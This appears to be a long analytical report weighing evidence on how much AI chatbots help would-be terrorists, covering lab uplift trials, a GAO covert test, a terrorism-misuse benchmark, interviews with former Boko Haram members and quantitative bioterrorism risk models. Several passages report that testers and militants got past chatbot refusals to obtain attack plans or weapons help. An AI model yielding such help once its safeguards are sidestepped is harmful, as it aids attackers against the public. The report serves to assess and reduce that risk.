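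An obvious objection is that nobody followed the guidance, so its accuracy shows what the models know but not how much uplift they would give a person. Most of Active Site's novices failed even though they had newer models than these. The bomb-maker is also a doubtful precedent, partly because he is a single success picked out afterwards and partly because written recipes work better for chemistry than for growing living things.

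But Active Site's trial also gives Brent and McKelvey some support. The researchers had expected novices to find growing cells hard, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the participants with only the internet managed it. This kind of tacit knowledge was therefore easier to acquire than experts had thought. Because these participants acquired it without AI, though, there is less for AI to add.

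Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) make a similar point in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an essay for SecureBio. They rank laboratory skills by learning time, from basic handling, which takes days with a teacher or weeks without one, to diagnosing a failure that no manual describes, which takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Their evidence that many people have these skills is good, but much of it concerns students, who usually have teachers and working laboratories. Their claim about the simplest route matters most, and it is harder to check in public.

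*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) is the most informative study so far. It re-examines Active Site's records, using the conversations and notebooks of the participants who had AI. One task required them to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and assemble them. Choosing the pieces is a computational problem, so AI should have been able to help. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 people who requested materials had requested the right ones. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made poor hands-on skill look like the main cause of failure.

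The notebooks show that many people had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. The models had often given bad advice, and only 29 people used both the right pieces and the right method. Counting the 12 successes against those 29 gives a success rate at the bench of 41 percent, about twice what the original figures implied.

The 41 percent is probably too high for novices in general, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, more than half of them failed. Both bad advice and lack of skill seem to have held people back, and a better model would certainly help with the first. It might help with the second, but nobody has shown that it would. (Mak is an author of both SecureBio pieces, so they are not independent of each other.)

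### How far the models have moved

| Trial | Models | Work |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Unnamed models from summer 2023 | Attack plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 | Written answers |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Acquisition plans |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Claude, version unspecified | Laboratory |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | ChatGPT o1 | Laboratory |
| Hong and colleagues | Mainly Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 from August 2025 | Laboratory |
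| Zhang and colleagues | Mainly o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude models up to Opus 4 | Computer-based problems |
| Gupta and colleagues | An unnamed model, before its release | Attack plans |

None of the models named in the laboratory trials was released after August 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled Active Site's participants, and that they handle badly worded questions much better. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably show more uplift, but how much more is unclear because a novice would still have to carry out the better advice.

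Trials cannot easily keep up with new models. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, describes uplift studies as expensive, slow and ethically constrained. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after their trial ended. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists reported on a discussion in which experts saw a widening gap between what a model can do and what testers can demonstrate about it.

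Some people conclude that governments should not wait for laboratory trials. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* (2026) relays the argument that in this field missing a real danger does far more harm than a false alarm, so waiting for certainty is itself a risk. This is a fair reason to take minor precautions now, such as better filters, but a weaker reason to take drastic ones, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how people respond to it. A filter that blocks some harmless questions does much less harm than a halt to AI development would.

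### What the trials leave out

The participants were volunteers, and none of them wanted to hurt anyone. A trial therefore cannot show whether AI makes people more likely to attempt an attack, or whether would-be attackers resemble Boston undergraduates. Using a trial's result to estimate expected deaths requires assumptions about both, and about everything else that could stop an attack.

An eight-week trial also cannot show how people behave over many months. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and offered a bonus for finishing, yet 25 of the 153 dropped out or missed too many sessions. Someone working alone, without pay and with repeated failures, might give up sooner. But a committed person might work far longer than the 156 hours Active Site allowed, and could study between sessions, which its participants could not. AI might help people persist by getting them past early obstacles,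 but nobody has measured this over a realistic period.

No participant had to hide from the police. Active Site's novices never bought suspicious materials, rented a building or explained themselves to a neighbour. Amazon's experts did estimate whether security forces would stop each plan, but such estimates are hard to check. The trials also provide little evidence on whether a public chatbot would have given this help at all. The US Government Accountability Office examined that question in covert tests.

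Most of the trials concern novices, who may not be the people AI helps most. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology could gain more than a complete beginner, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. A trial that finds little uplift among beginners doesn't rule out a larger gain for people with some training.

The trials also assume that a person does the lab work, which is increasingly doubtful. Chan and colleagues describe experiments in which a robot assembled DNA by following instructions that an AI model had written. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. If machines do the pipetting, testing how well novices pipette is a poor measure of how much AI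 helps an attacker.

AutoDNA is still far from removing the need for skilled people. Scientists built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals, kept it supplied and stepped in when equipment failed. Its demonstrations used only DNA and similar molecules, without living cells. A novice who wanted to misuse such a laboratory would first need access to one, and the people who run it might notice what the novice was asking for.

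## Checking what public chatbots reveal and how terrorists use them

Testers have posed as attackers to see whether public chatbots, with their safeguards running, would help someone plan an attack. To learn whether and how terrorists use chatbots, researchers have interviewed former terrorists and collected police statements about real plots. This evidence addresses questions that controlled trials do not, and it is closer to the actual danger than any trial. But it is a worse guide to how much AI adds to an attacker's abilities, because nobody has compared the attackers with similar people who had no AI.

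### The GAO's covert test

In April 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which does research and audits for Congress, tried to get attack plans out of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released that November, reports that they got a feasible plan from each one in under 12 hours. Two plans were for bombings meant to kill many people, and the other two were for attacks on the electrical grid meant to do economic damage.

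In every case, the platforms' safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts. One expert was a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). These checks make the plans credible, though GAO did not carry them out.

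GAO acknowledges that the information was not new. It is concerned about speed, because the platforms turned scattered public information into a plan within hours rather than weeks or months. This is the closest the study comes to measuring uplift, but it is also the weakest part, because GAO had no second team prepare the same attacks with only a search engine. It is also unclear how much the saved time matters. A patient attacker would have done the research anyway, so the time saved matters more for someone who would otherwise have lost interest. It also gives the police less time to notice a plot.

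The test was also very small. According to ABC News, the investigators randomly assigned each platform to a bombing or a grid attack and ran the experiment once per platform. Even if every platform had only a 47 percent chance of producing a feasible plan, all four would still produce one about one time in twenty. So the result shows that the safeguards could fail on all four platforms, but not how often. GAO also withheld which platform produced which plan, so nobody can use the study to rank the platforms.

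All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the test in the spring. They may have, but the test was done too early to confirm it.

The GAO study did not cover CBRN weapons. Companies have concentrated on preventing CBRN misuse, so safeguards that failed to block questions about a bombing might still block questions about viruses. The study therefore doesn't show whether public chatbots would help someone start a pandemic.

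### Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism (2026), a British non-profit, ran a much broader test and launched it at the United Nations in July. In the pilot, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The test covered 26 kinds of terrorist misuse, including bomb-making and ways of avoiding detection, although some accounts describe it as a test about weapons of mass destruction. Each prompt was a single question, and the testers did not follow up or try again after a refusal, so a persistent user would probably have got more from the models.

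The graders judged a model's willingness to answer separately from the value of its answer. To judge the value, they used automated web searches to collect what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and counted only what the model added. For CBRN weapons and explosives they also considered accuracy, since a wrong answer doesn't help an attacker, however confident it sounds. About a third of the responses gave real help. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism in The Hague, reports this as a third of the models, which is a different claim because nearly every model could give some helpful answers while only a third of all answers were helpful.

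The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. In another 15 percent of cases, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it, so counting warnings as refusals would overstate the refusal rate at 72 percent. With the technical content unchanged, compliance ranged from 17 to 42 percent depending on the reason the user gave for asking.

Refusal rates also varied by subject. DW quotes the finding that models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms.

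In the most alarming result, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer on CBRN weapons or explosives that went beyond what the searches had found. Nine gave accurate instructions that someone could act on. But this category covers both kinds of weapon, and Tech Against Terrorism's example is about explosives, so the figures do not show how many models would help with a biological weapon.

The search baseline helps address the objection that everything is already on the internet, which GAO's test could not do. However, it does not replace a comparison group of people, because the laboratory trials showed that good answers from a model do not always help a novice much.

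The averages also give a little-used model the same weight as ChatGPT. Two of the 27 models were versions whose safety training someone had deliberately removed, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. These two do not explain the poor overall result, because if every model received about the same number of prompts, dropping them would lower the share of prompts that got something other than a full refusal only from 43 percent to about 39 percent.

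In October 2026 the organisation published a larger follow-up. It tested more than 130 AI systems, and 60 percent failed, according to *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026). CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives the same figure. The July and October figures don't show that safeguards got worse, because the July figure is a share of responses, while the October figure is a share of systems and depends on where the testers set the pass mark.

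### AI inside Boko Haram

The most detailed account of how a terrorist group uses AI comes from Nigeria. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, University of Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich (2026) describes interviewing former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement, in summer 2025 and early 2026. The university published her full study in July 2026. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that she held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 people from the movement's two rival factions. One of these, Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), belongs to Islamic State's network.

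Former ISWAP members said that foreign jihadists came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to teach selected commanders to use AI. Between 30 and 50 leaders and fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and gave help afterwards. Members of the other faction said that different jihadist contacts had trained them. Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the tools and had to send their questions to a commander or the team.

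Former members told Juelich that they had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to identify captured weapons, fix faulty ones, improve explosive devices, plan attacks and review what had gone wrong. They also asked about logistics and how to keep their operations secret. One former fighter said the group had learned from AI to send 20 men where it had once sent 200 and lost 60. When a platform refused a question, trained members usually found a way round the refusal or asked the outside trainers for help.

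None of this involved weapons of mass destruction. HSToday reports that some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but the uses they described were all conventional. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes AI as a "force multiplier" for the group's existing tactics more than a source of new weapons.

Juelich told AFP that terrorist groups had adopted AI faster and more systematically than researchers had thought (eNCA, *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*). Her findings support this for Boko Haram. Members of two rival factions, with different trainers, described similar arrangements, which makes it less likely that a few people invented or exaggerated them. It is less certain whether other groups have gone as far. According to her report, as quoted by ASIS International, Islamic State has probably given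 similar training to its other affiliates. This is a reasonable inference from how the organisation shares skills, but the interviews provide no direct evidence of it.

The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's attacks, and HSToday notes that it does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members said their explosives became more powerful and their attacks better coordinated. But bomb-makers also improve with practice, and an armed group that loses 60 men in one attack has good reason to change its tactics even without AI. Separating AI's contribution from ordinary learning would require something like a comparison between units with access to an AI team and similar units without one.

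Interviews are also selective. Everyone Juelich spoke to had left the movement, could be reached and was willing to talk. MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) quotes her as saying that it is generally hard to get people to discuss this, and that she succeeded only after nearly a decade of work on the case. According to ADF Magazine, her interviewees were mid-level commanders and technical specialists. They knew far more about AI than ordinary fighters would, so they were the right people to ask how the group used it, but they may have overrated its importance. The interviews could also understate the group's use of AI, because people who have left cannot report what the group has done since.

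Most of the reported use dates from 2024. Today's models would probably give better advice, but the companies say their safeguards have improved considerably since then. Juelich's study cannot show which change matters more, but GAO's test suggests that determined users could still get past the safeguards on the leading platforms in spring 2026.

### Attacks and plots elsewhere

Police and researchers have also reported AI use in attacks and plots by individuals and small cells. The table lists the better-known cases. It draws on ABC News, ICCT, Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*, McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, and Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*

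| Case | Reported contribution of AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cybertruck bombing, Las Vegas, January 2025 | Help with building an explosive device | Law enforcement |
| Red Fort attack, New Delhi, November 2025 | Research on bomb-making by an al-Qaeda-aligned cell | Tech Against Terrorism |
| School shooting, Tumbler Ridge, Canada, February 2026 | Planning | Authorities |
| Mass shooting, Florida | Planning | Authorities |
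| Attack in Pirkkala, Finland | Possibly planning | Windeler and Rice |
| Alleged school attack plot, Montreal, August 2026 | Possibly planning | Police allegation |

"Planning" can mean anything from writing a detailed timetable to asking a few idle questions, and in most of these cases the public does not know which it was. Only the Las Vegas and New Delhi cases involve a specific technical task. Windeler and Rice, who are developing a test of how chatbots handle conversations about extremism, say only that AI "may have been used" in Florida and Pirkkala. ABC News, however, reports that authorities say the Florida gunman did use it.

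ICCT has identified at least eleven plots in Europe and North America since the start of 2025 that involved generative AI. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 public cases worldwide in which AI acted as an "operational assistant", and links them to more than 70 deaths, though its count includes mass violence with no terrorist motive. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) describes research by Broekaert and Webber, who found that documented plots involving AI rose significantly during 2025. The plotters used AI to learn faster, picture how an attack might unfold and get step-by-step guidance.

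The figure of 70 deaths covers everyone killed in attacks where the attacker used AI, including people the attacker would have killed anyway. Some rise in cases is also expected as chatbots become popular. If chatbot use among young men grows from 10 percent to 50 percent in two years, and plotters are like other young men in this respect, the number of plots involving AI will grow fivefold even if AI helps none of them. Investigators may also have started looking for chatbot records more often.

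Neves, an analyst interviewed by DW, asks whether an AI system gives people information they could not otherwise obtain, and whether that makes a real difference. In most known cases the information was probably available elsewhere, since instructions for bombs are easy to find online. But requiring new information is too strict a test of uplift, because a chatbot can also correct a mistake, answer a follow-up question or encourage someone who might have given up, none of which a list of web pages does. To show uplift in a particular case, investigators would need evidence that the attacker had been stuck and that AI got them past the problem. Chat logs could contain such evidence, but police rarely publish them in full.

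AI companies can see these conversations when they happen on their own servers, and they sometimes disclose what they find. In September 2026, Anthropic said that users in Yemen had tried to build missiles with its model and failed, according to ABC News. A disclosure like this records an attempt that no court case would have revealed, but it is a poor basis for estimating how common such attempts are, because companies report only what they detect and choose to publish. Banning an account also does not show what its owner did next, and companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

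Detecting a dangerous user does little good unless someone acts on it. Windeler and Rice report that before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting local police about the potential threat, but the company did not. The weak point in that case was the company's decision about the warning, which better refusals by the chatbot would not have changed.

### Why the lack of CBRN cases is weak evidence

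None of the cases in the table involved CBRN weapons, and neither did the uses of AI that Boko Haram's former members described. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view that AI adds little to the danger from such weapons. The Boko Haram accounts are particularly strong evidence because the group had specialised AI teams and years of practice.

But deadly biological attacks were so rare before AI that a few years without one are unsurprising. The 2015 analysis of bioterrorism incidents found one deadly case between 1972 and 2014, or about one in 43 years. If AI had made such attacks ten times as frequent from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the expected number by the end of 2026 would still be less than one, and the chance of seeing none would be about 39 percent. Four years without an attack therefore cannot rule out a tenfold increase, though they do make a hundredfold increase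 unlikely.

Plots also usually become public late, through an arrest, a trial or an attack that may come months or years after the plotter first consulted a chatbot. Most known cases are therefore better evidence about the models of 2024 and 2025 than about those now in use. Plotters who give up may leave no public record.

### Conventional attacks or rare catastrophes

Some security analysts think companies and governments are worrying about the wrong thing, because all the evidence of AI use concerns guns, bombs and battlefield tactics. Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues in Breaking Defense that terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with conventional weapons, and that AI could help them fix the technical incompetence and poor logistics that cause many of their attacks to fail. CSIS also expects the effect of AI on terrorism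 to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and reports that guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80 percent of attacks in the last decade.

Brobst illustrates the potential harm with pairs of attacks. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14 and the 2015 Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes most of the difference within each pair to knowledge, planning and logistics. This seems too simple, because the Paris attackers belonged to an organisation that could send a team, whereas the San Bernardino attackers were a married couple. By Brobst's own account, the Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel, so others could have learned it in the decades since without AI. Nobody has carried out another bombing on that scale in the United States,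 which suggests that lack of knowledge is not the only obstacle.

His argument works better for organised groups. He imagines militants who capture a heavy machine gun and use AI to translate the manual. Former Boko Haram members told Juelich something similar about captured weapons. Such a group already has fighters, weapons and territory, so a small improvement can lead to many more deaths. According to ASIS International, the conflict with Boko Haram has killed about 43,000 people since the early 2000s, or very roughly 2,000 a year. If AI raised that toll by 5 percent, about 100 more people would die each year, more than the total deaths in all the cases Tech Against Terrorism has recorded.

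Brobst argues that companies neglect conventional attacks, since they hire CBRN specialists, discuss CBRN threats in their risk reports and fund outside work on them, while making little comparable effort on guns and bombs. This describes their priorities fairly, but it does not show that their models' safeguards are weaker against conventional attacks. In Tech Against Terrorism's pilot, the models refused requests about explosives far more often than requests about improvised chemical weapons. Most of those models were open-weight, though, and the pattern may differ for models from the leading companies that Brobst criticises.

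People who defend the emphasis on CBRN reply that a rare attack could kill far more people than all the common ones combined. Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of capability has held back mass-casualty attacks more than a lack of motive, and that frontier models are beginning to provide the missing capability. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, a paper from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that AI developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern.

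Someone can accept all the evidence that terrorists use AI for conventional attacks and still reasonably put biological weapons first. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that terrorists kill 8,000 people a year with conventional weapons and AI raises this by 5 percent, or 400 deaths. AI would add as many expected deaths if it raised the yearly probability of a pandemic that killed 10 million people by one in 25,000. No covert test or set of interviews could detect a change that small.

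The reply is much weaker for chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person. Brobst points out that attacks with explosives have often been deadlier than the worst chemical terrorist attack.

Filters are also better suited to blocking help with dangerous viruses than to blocking much of what Boko Haram wanted. Few people need detailed help with making a dangerous virus, so a filter that blocks it inconveniences a fairly small number of researchers. Much of what Boko Haram wanted was ordinary help, such as translating a manual, planning supplies and working out why a plan failed. Millions of people use chatbots for these tasks, and blocking them would make the product much less useful. Brobst proposes stronger safeguards on weapons manuals, and wants companies to work with law enforcement to identify the accounts of people who may be planning attacks, even when their individual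 questions break no rules. The second proposal fits the evidence better, although it would require companies to watch their users more closely.

The choice of emphasis also affects the argument for restricting AI development. Boko Haram's reported gains came mostly from models that were available in 2024, and halting the training of stronger models would not undo them. If conventional attacks are the main concern, a halt could prevent only the extra help future models would give. The case for halting development because of terrorism therefore depends mostly on biological weapons, for which there are no known cases of AI giving terrorists useful help.

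## Putting a number on the risk

With no AI-assisted biological attack to count, analysts estimate the risk by splitting an attack into stages and putting a number on each. The simplest version has three factors:

> Expected deaths per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × deaths per successful attack

"Expected" here means an average. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people counts as 1,000 expected deaths a year, even though nearly every year would pass without such an attack.

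AI could change all three factors. Better advice raises the chance of success, which uplift trials try to measure. Attempts might become more common because AI can adapt its guidance as a human adviser would while letting an attacker keep working alone, as Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) point out in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*. Deaths per attack would rise if AI helped someone design a worse pathogen. Kempkey and colleagues think AI-assisted planning will probably raise the number of attempts and their chance of success, but they see higher severity only as "a realistic possibility", because the physical obstacles to a large attack remain. They warn that these judgements are about direction, not size, so an increase they call "highly likely" could still be tiny. The judgements also assume that non-state actors get hold of capable enough AI.

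### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that without AI somebody tries to start a pandemic once every ten years and that one attempt in 100 succeeds. Of every 100 successful attacks, 99 kill 100,000 people each and one kills 90 million. The average successful attack then kills about a million people, and the expected toll is 0.1 × 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 1,000 deaths a year.

If AI multiplies the chance of success by 1.4, the toll rises from 1,000 to 1,400. That multiplier is Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task in Active Site's laboratory trial. The table shows how much the original toll of 1,000 changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

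| Assumption changed | Range | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the chance of success | 0.74 to 2.6 times, the plausible range from the trial | 740 to 2,600 |
| Number of attempts | One a century to one a year | 100 to 10,000 |
| Deaths in the worst case | 9 million to 900 million | 190 to 9,100 |

The trial figure covers only one laboratory task, so it may understate the effect on a whole attack. If AI helped that much at each of four independent steps, it would multiply the chance of success by about 3.8. A future model might help more, but even a fivefold increase in the chance of success would change the risk estimate less than the disagreement over how many attempts to expect.

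An uplift trial measures a multiplier, but the number of deaths AI adds also depends on other assumptions, such as how often somebody attempts an attack. With the same multiplier of 1.4, AI adds 40 deaths a year if somebody tries once a century, 400 if somebody tries once a decade, and 4,000 if somebody tries every year. Two people could therefore accept the results of every uplift trial and still differ by a factor of 100 in their estimates of the added deaths.

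### The GovAI model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, builds a much more detailed model for GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy. The model covers one threat, in which an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, makes a contagious virus and starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti chose these attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. The model excludes larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, as well as anthrax, chemical weapons and state programmes, so Righetti suggests treating the result as a lower bound on the total biological risk.

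The calculation has six factors. Four of them vary with the attacker's education:

| Factor, without further help from AI | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Share of those who could also carry out the attack | 65% | 26% | 26% |
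| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |

The remaining two are the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about 20 percent, and the average number of deaths if it does, about 2.5 million. (Anyone checking the original should know that a row in its summary tables is labelled as the share of attackers who would be caught, but the numbers in it are success rates.)

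The evidence behind these inputs varies widely in quality. American degree and wealth statistics give a reasonable idea of how many people have the training and the money. For laboratory success, Righetti had no public trial to draw on, so he combined earlier expert estimates, a survey and error rates in other technical work, including surgery. He also estimates, from past bomb plots and a survey, that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles, and checks this against how long people stick to diets and gym memberships. If that is right, AI would have to help novices succeed within three to six months to make a large difference, since few would continue for longer.

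For the step from laboratory to attack, the model uses a database in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological weapons obtained them. Righetti adjusts this rate upwards because anyone who has already made a virus is probably more competent than the average plotter. The estimate of deaths is based on natural epidemics.

The evidence is weakest for intent. Righetti judges that roughly two people with science degrees in the past 30 years might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could have, and compares this with how often Americans have plotted to kill a president. Public records may miss most cases. They include about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, or one every three years, but some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year actually had such intentions.

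Multiplying these factors gives a 0.15 percent chance per year that a lone attacker starts an epidemic, or about one in 670 years, and an average of around 2,000 deaths a year. Righetti then considers a future AI that passes two tests. In a controlled trial, it enables an extra 10 percent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months, and it helps people write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory. Without new safeguards, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises to about 1 percent and the average to 14,000 deaths a year. If AI could also identify a virus likely to spread as COVID-19 did, the average would reach about 52,000. The higher estimates depend on AI passing both tests, and the models in Active Site's trial showed no sign of passing the laboratory one.

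### What drives the result

Without AI, biologists with PhDs account for about 70 percent of the risk, although they are less than a thousandth of the people in the model. In the AI scenario, most of the risk shifts to people with less training. The model thus quantifies Karnofsky's argument about the two populations.

But besides greater laboratory skill among graduates, Righetti assumes that success rates would double among PhDs and rise about tenfold or more among everyone else. Righetti also assumes that twice as many people outside the PhD group would try, because AI would make success look more likely. If the number of people willing to try stayed the same, nearly half of the increase in risk would disappear, according to a recalculation from the central values. No uplift trial has measured willingness to try.

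In Righetti's tests of the model, skill and intent interact strongly. Raising graduates' laboratory success to 10 percent, with everything else fixed, leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year. Raising only their intent, to one in a million (about 33 times the starting value), leaves expected deaths below 33,000. Doing both raises the total above 100,000.

The published intervals are very wide. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 146 to 35,000 deaths a year without AI, and from about 1,200 to 305,000 in the scenario where AI helps with laboratory work and planning. Both ranges depend on the same uncertain inputs, so their overlap does not mean that AI might make no difference.

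The phrase "expected deaths" can also mislead, because the headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, with half of the simulated results above them and half below. The averages are higher because a few simulations produce very high death tolls. Fitting a standard skewed curve to the published ranges puts the averages at roughly four times the medians. Cost-benefit analysis requires the average, so the headline figures probably understate the risk implied by Righetti's own assumptions.

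### What experts and forecasters expect

Righetti asked 11 reviewers for their own values. Six were subject experts and five were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. Their median chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1 percent a year without AI to 0.6 percent in the same scenario, and their median toll rose from 2,000 deaths to 8,000. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the reviewers had read a draft containing Righetti's reasoning, which may have pulled their answers closer to Righetti's. In several cases, one reviewer's plausible range also did not overlap with another's.

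A larger survey avoided the first problem. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert said 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The forecasters gave similar answers.

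The experts also considered an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. They put the risk in that case at 1.25 percent, but at only 0.4 percent if governments and companies also adopted strong model safeguards and compulsory synthesis screening. By their estimates, these measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI added. That figure is also an untested judgement, but anyone who cites the predicted rise as a reason to halt AI development should explain why the same experts' predicted fall deserves less trust.

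Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. Even so, respondents to a later survey put the yearly risk well below 1.5 percent. Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 experts and forecasters for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* before Active Site's results came out. The median estimate of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3 percent, and it was 0.2 percent among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results.

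One explanation is that the experts in the earlier survey assumed a model that could beat virologists on the test could also coach a novice in the laboratory. But o3 was one of the main models in Active Site's trial, where AI made no clear difference to how many people finished. Experts have thus underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and overestimated how much it would help in the laboratory. The median virologist predicted that 40 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, compared with the median superforecaster's prediction of 16 percent and an actual figure of 5 percent.

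The shift from 0.3 to 0.2 percent is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. In the first round, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. The range narrowed in the second round, after respondents had seen one another's forecasts, so the convergence partly reflects social influence.

Parry and colleagues also asked what a stronger trial result would mean. If 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI, against 5 percent without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would be 0.7 percent. A fivefold increase in novices' success rate would therefore only about double the risk. This makes sense because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill, and because the forecast also covers accidental releases from laboratories, which coaching novices would do little to change.

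The surveys and the GovAI model measure different events, and people who quote the percentages often leave this out.

| Source | Event | Without the assumed AI advance | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Lone attacker causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% a year | About 1% |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% a year | 0.6% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | People cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% a year | 1.5% |
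| Parry and colleagues | People cause an outbreak, accidentally or deliberately, with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028 | 0.7% |

### Turning test results into estimates

All these numbers depend on a judgment about what a test result means for a real attack. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a structured way to make it. Experts look at the hardest task a model can complete, infer what else such a model could probably do, and estimate the effect on each factor separately. They work alone first, then discuss their answers as a group. This makes their reasoning easier to inspect, but it cannot supply missing evidence.

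Suitable experts are also scarce. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants discussed using skilled forecasters instead, or AI models that simulate experts. The AI option is cheap, but it may hide the uncertainty that matters most. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compares human and simulated experts in a model of ransomware attacks. As the human experts considered more capable AI, they gave more weight to extreme outcomes, partly because nobody had yet observed such systems. The simulated experts did not show this pattern.

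### Whether a small chance of catastrophe should dominate

In the worked example, the attack that kills 90 million people accounts for about nine-tenths of the expected deaths, yet it would happen only once in 100,000 years. No historical record could confirm or refute that frequency. Righetti's model has a similar problem. Most of its sources imply that an epidemic kills between 1 million and 4.5 million people on average. Excluding epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers those averages to between 400,000 and 1.1 million.

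The argument for letting such cases dominate policy is that they account for most of the harm and past attacks are a poor guide to them. Carpenter and colleagues warn of the Lucretius problem, the habit of treating the worst event on record as the worst that could happen.

Critics can reply that this reasoning lets anyone win an argument by imagining a bigger disaster. The evidence is too weak to show whether the yearly chance is one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, yet expected deaths are a hundred times higher under the first figure than the second. An average that looks precise therefore mostly reflects guesses about the worst cases. The same method can also support the opposite policy, since slower AI progress could delay a vaccine against a natural pandemic, which also carries a small chance of millions of deaths.

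Carpenter and colleagues want to make guesses about the risk more rigorous, using American terrorism insurance as a model. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed imaginary attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write scenarios for AI catastrophes and a separate group of underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The two groups would repeat this many times. Because the underwriters don't write the scenarios, they can judge a frightening one to be very improbable.

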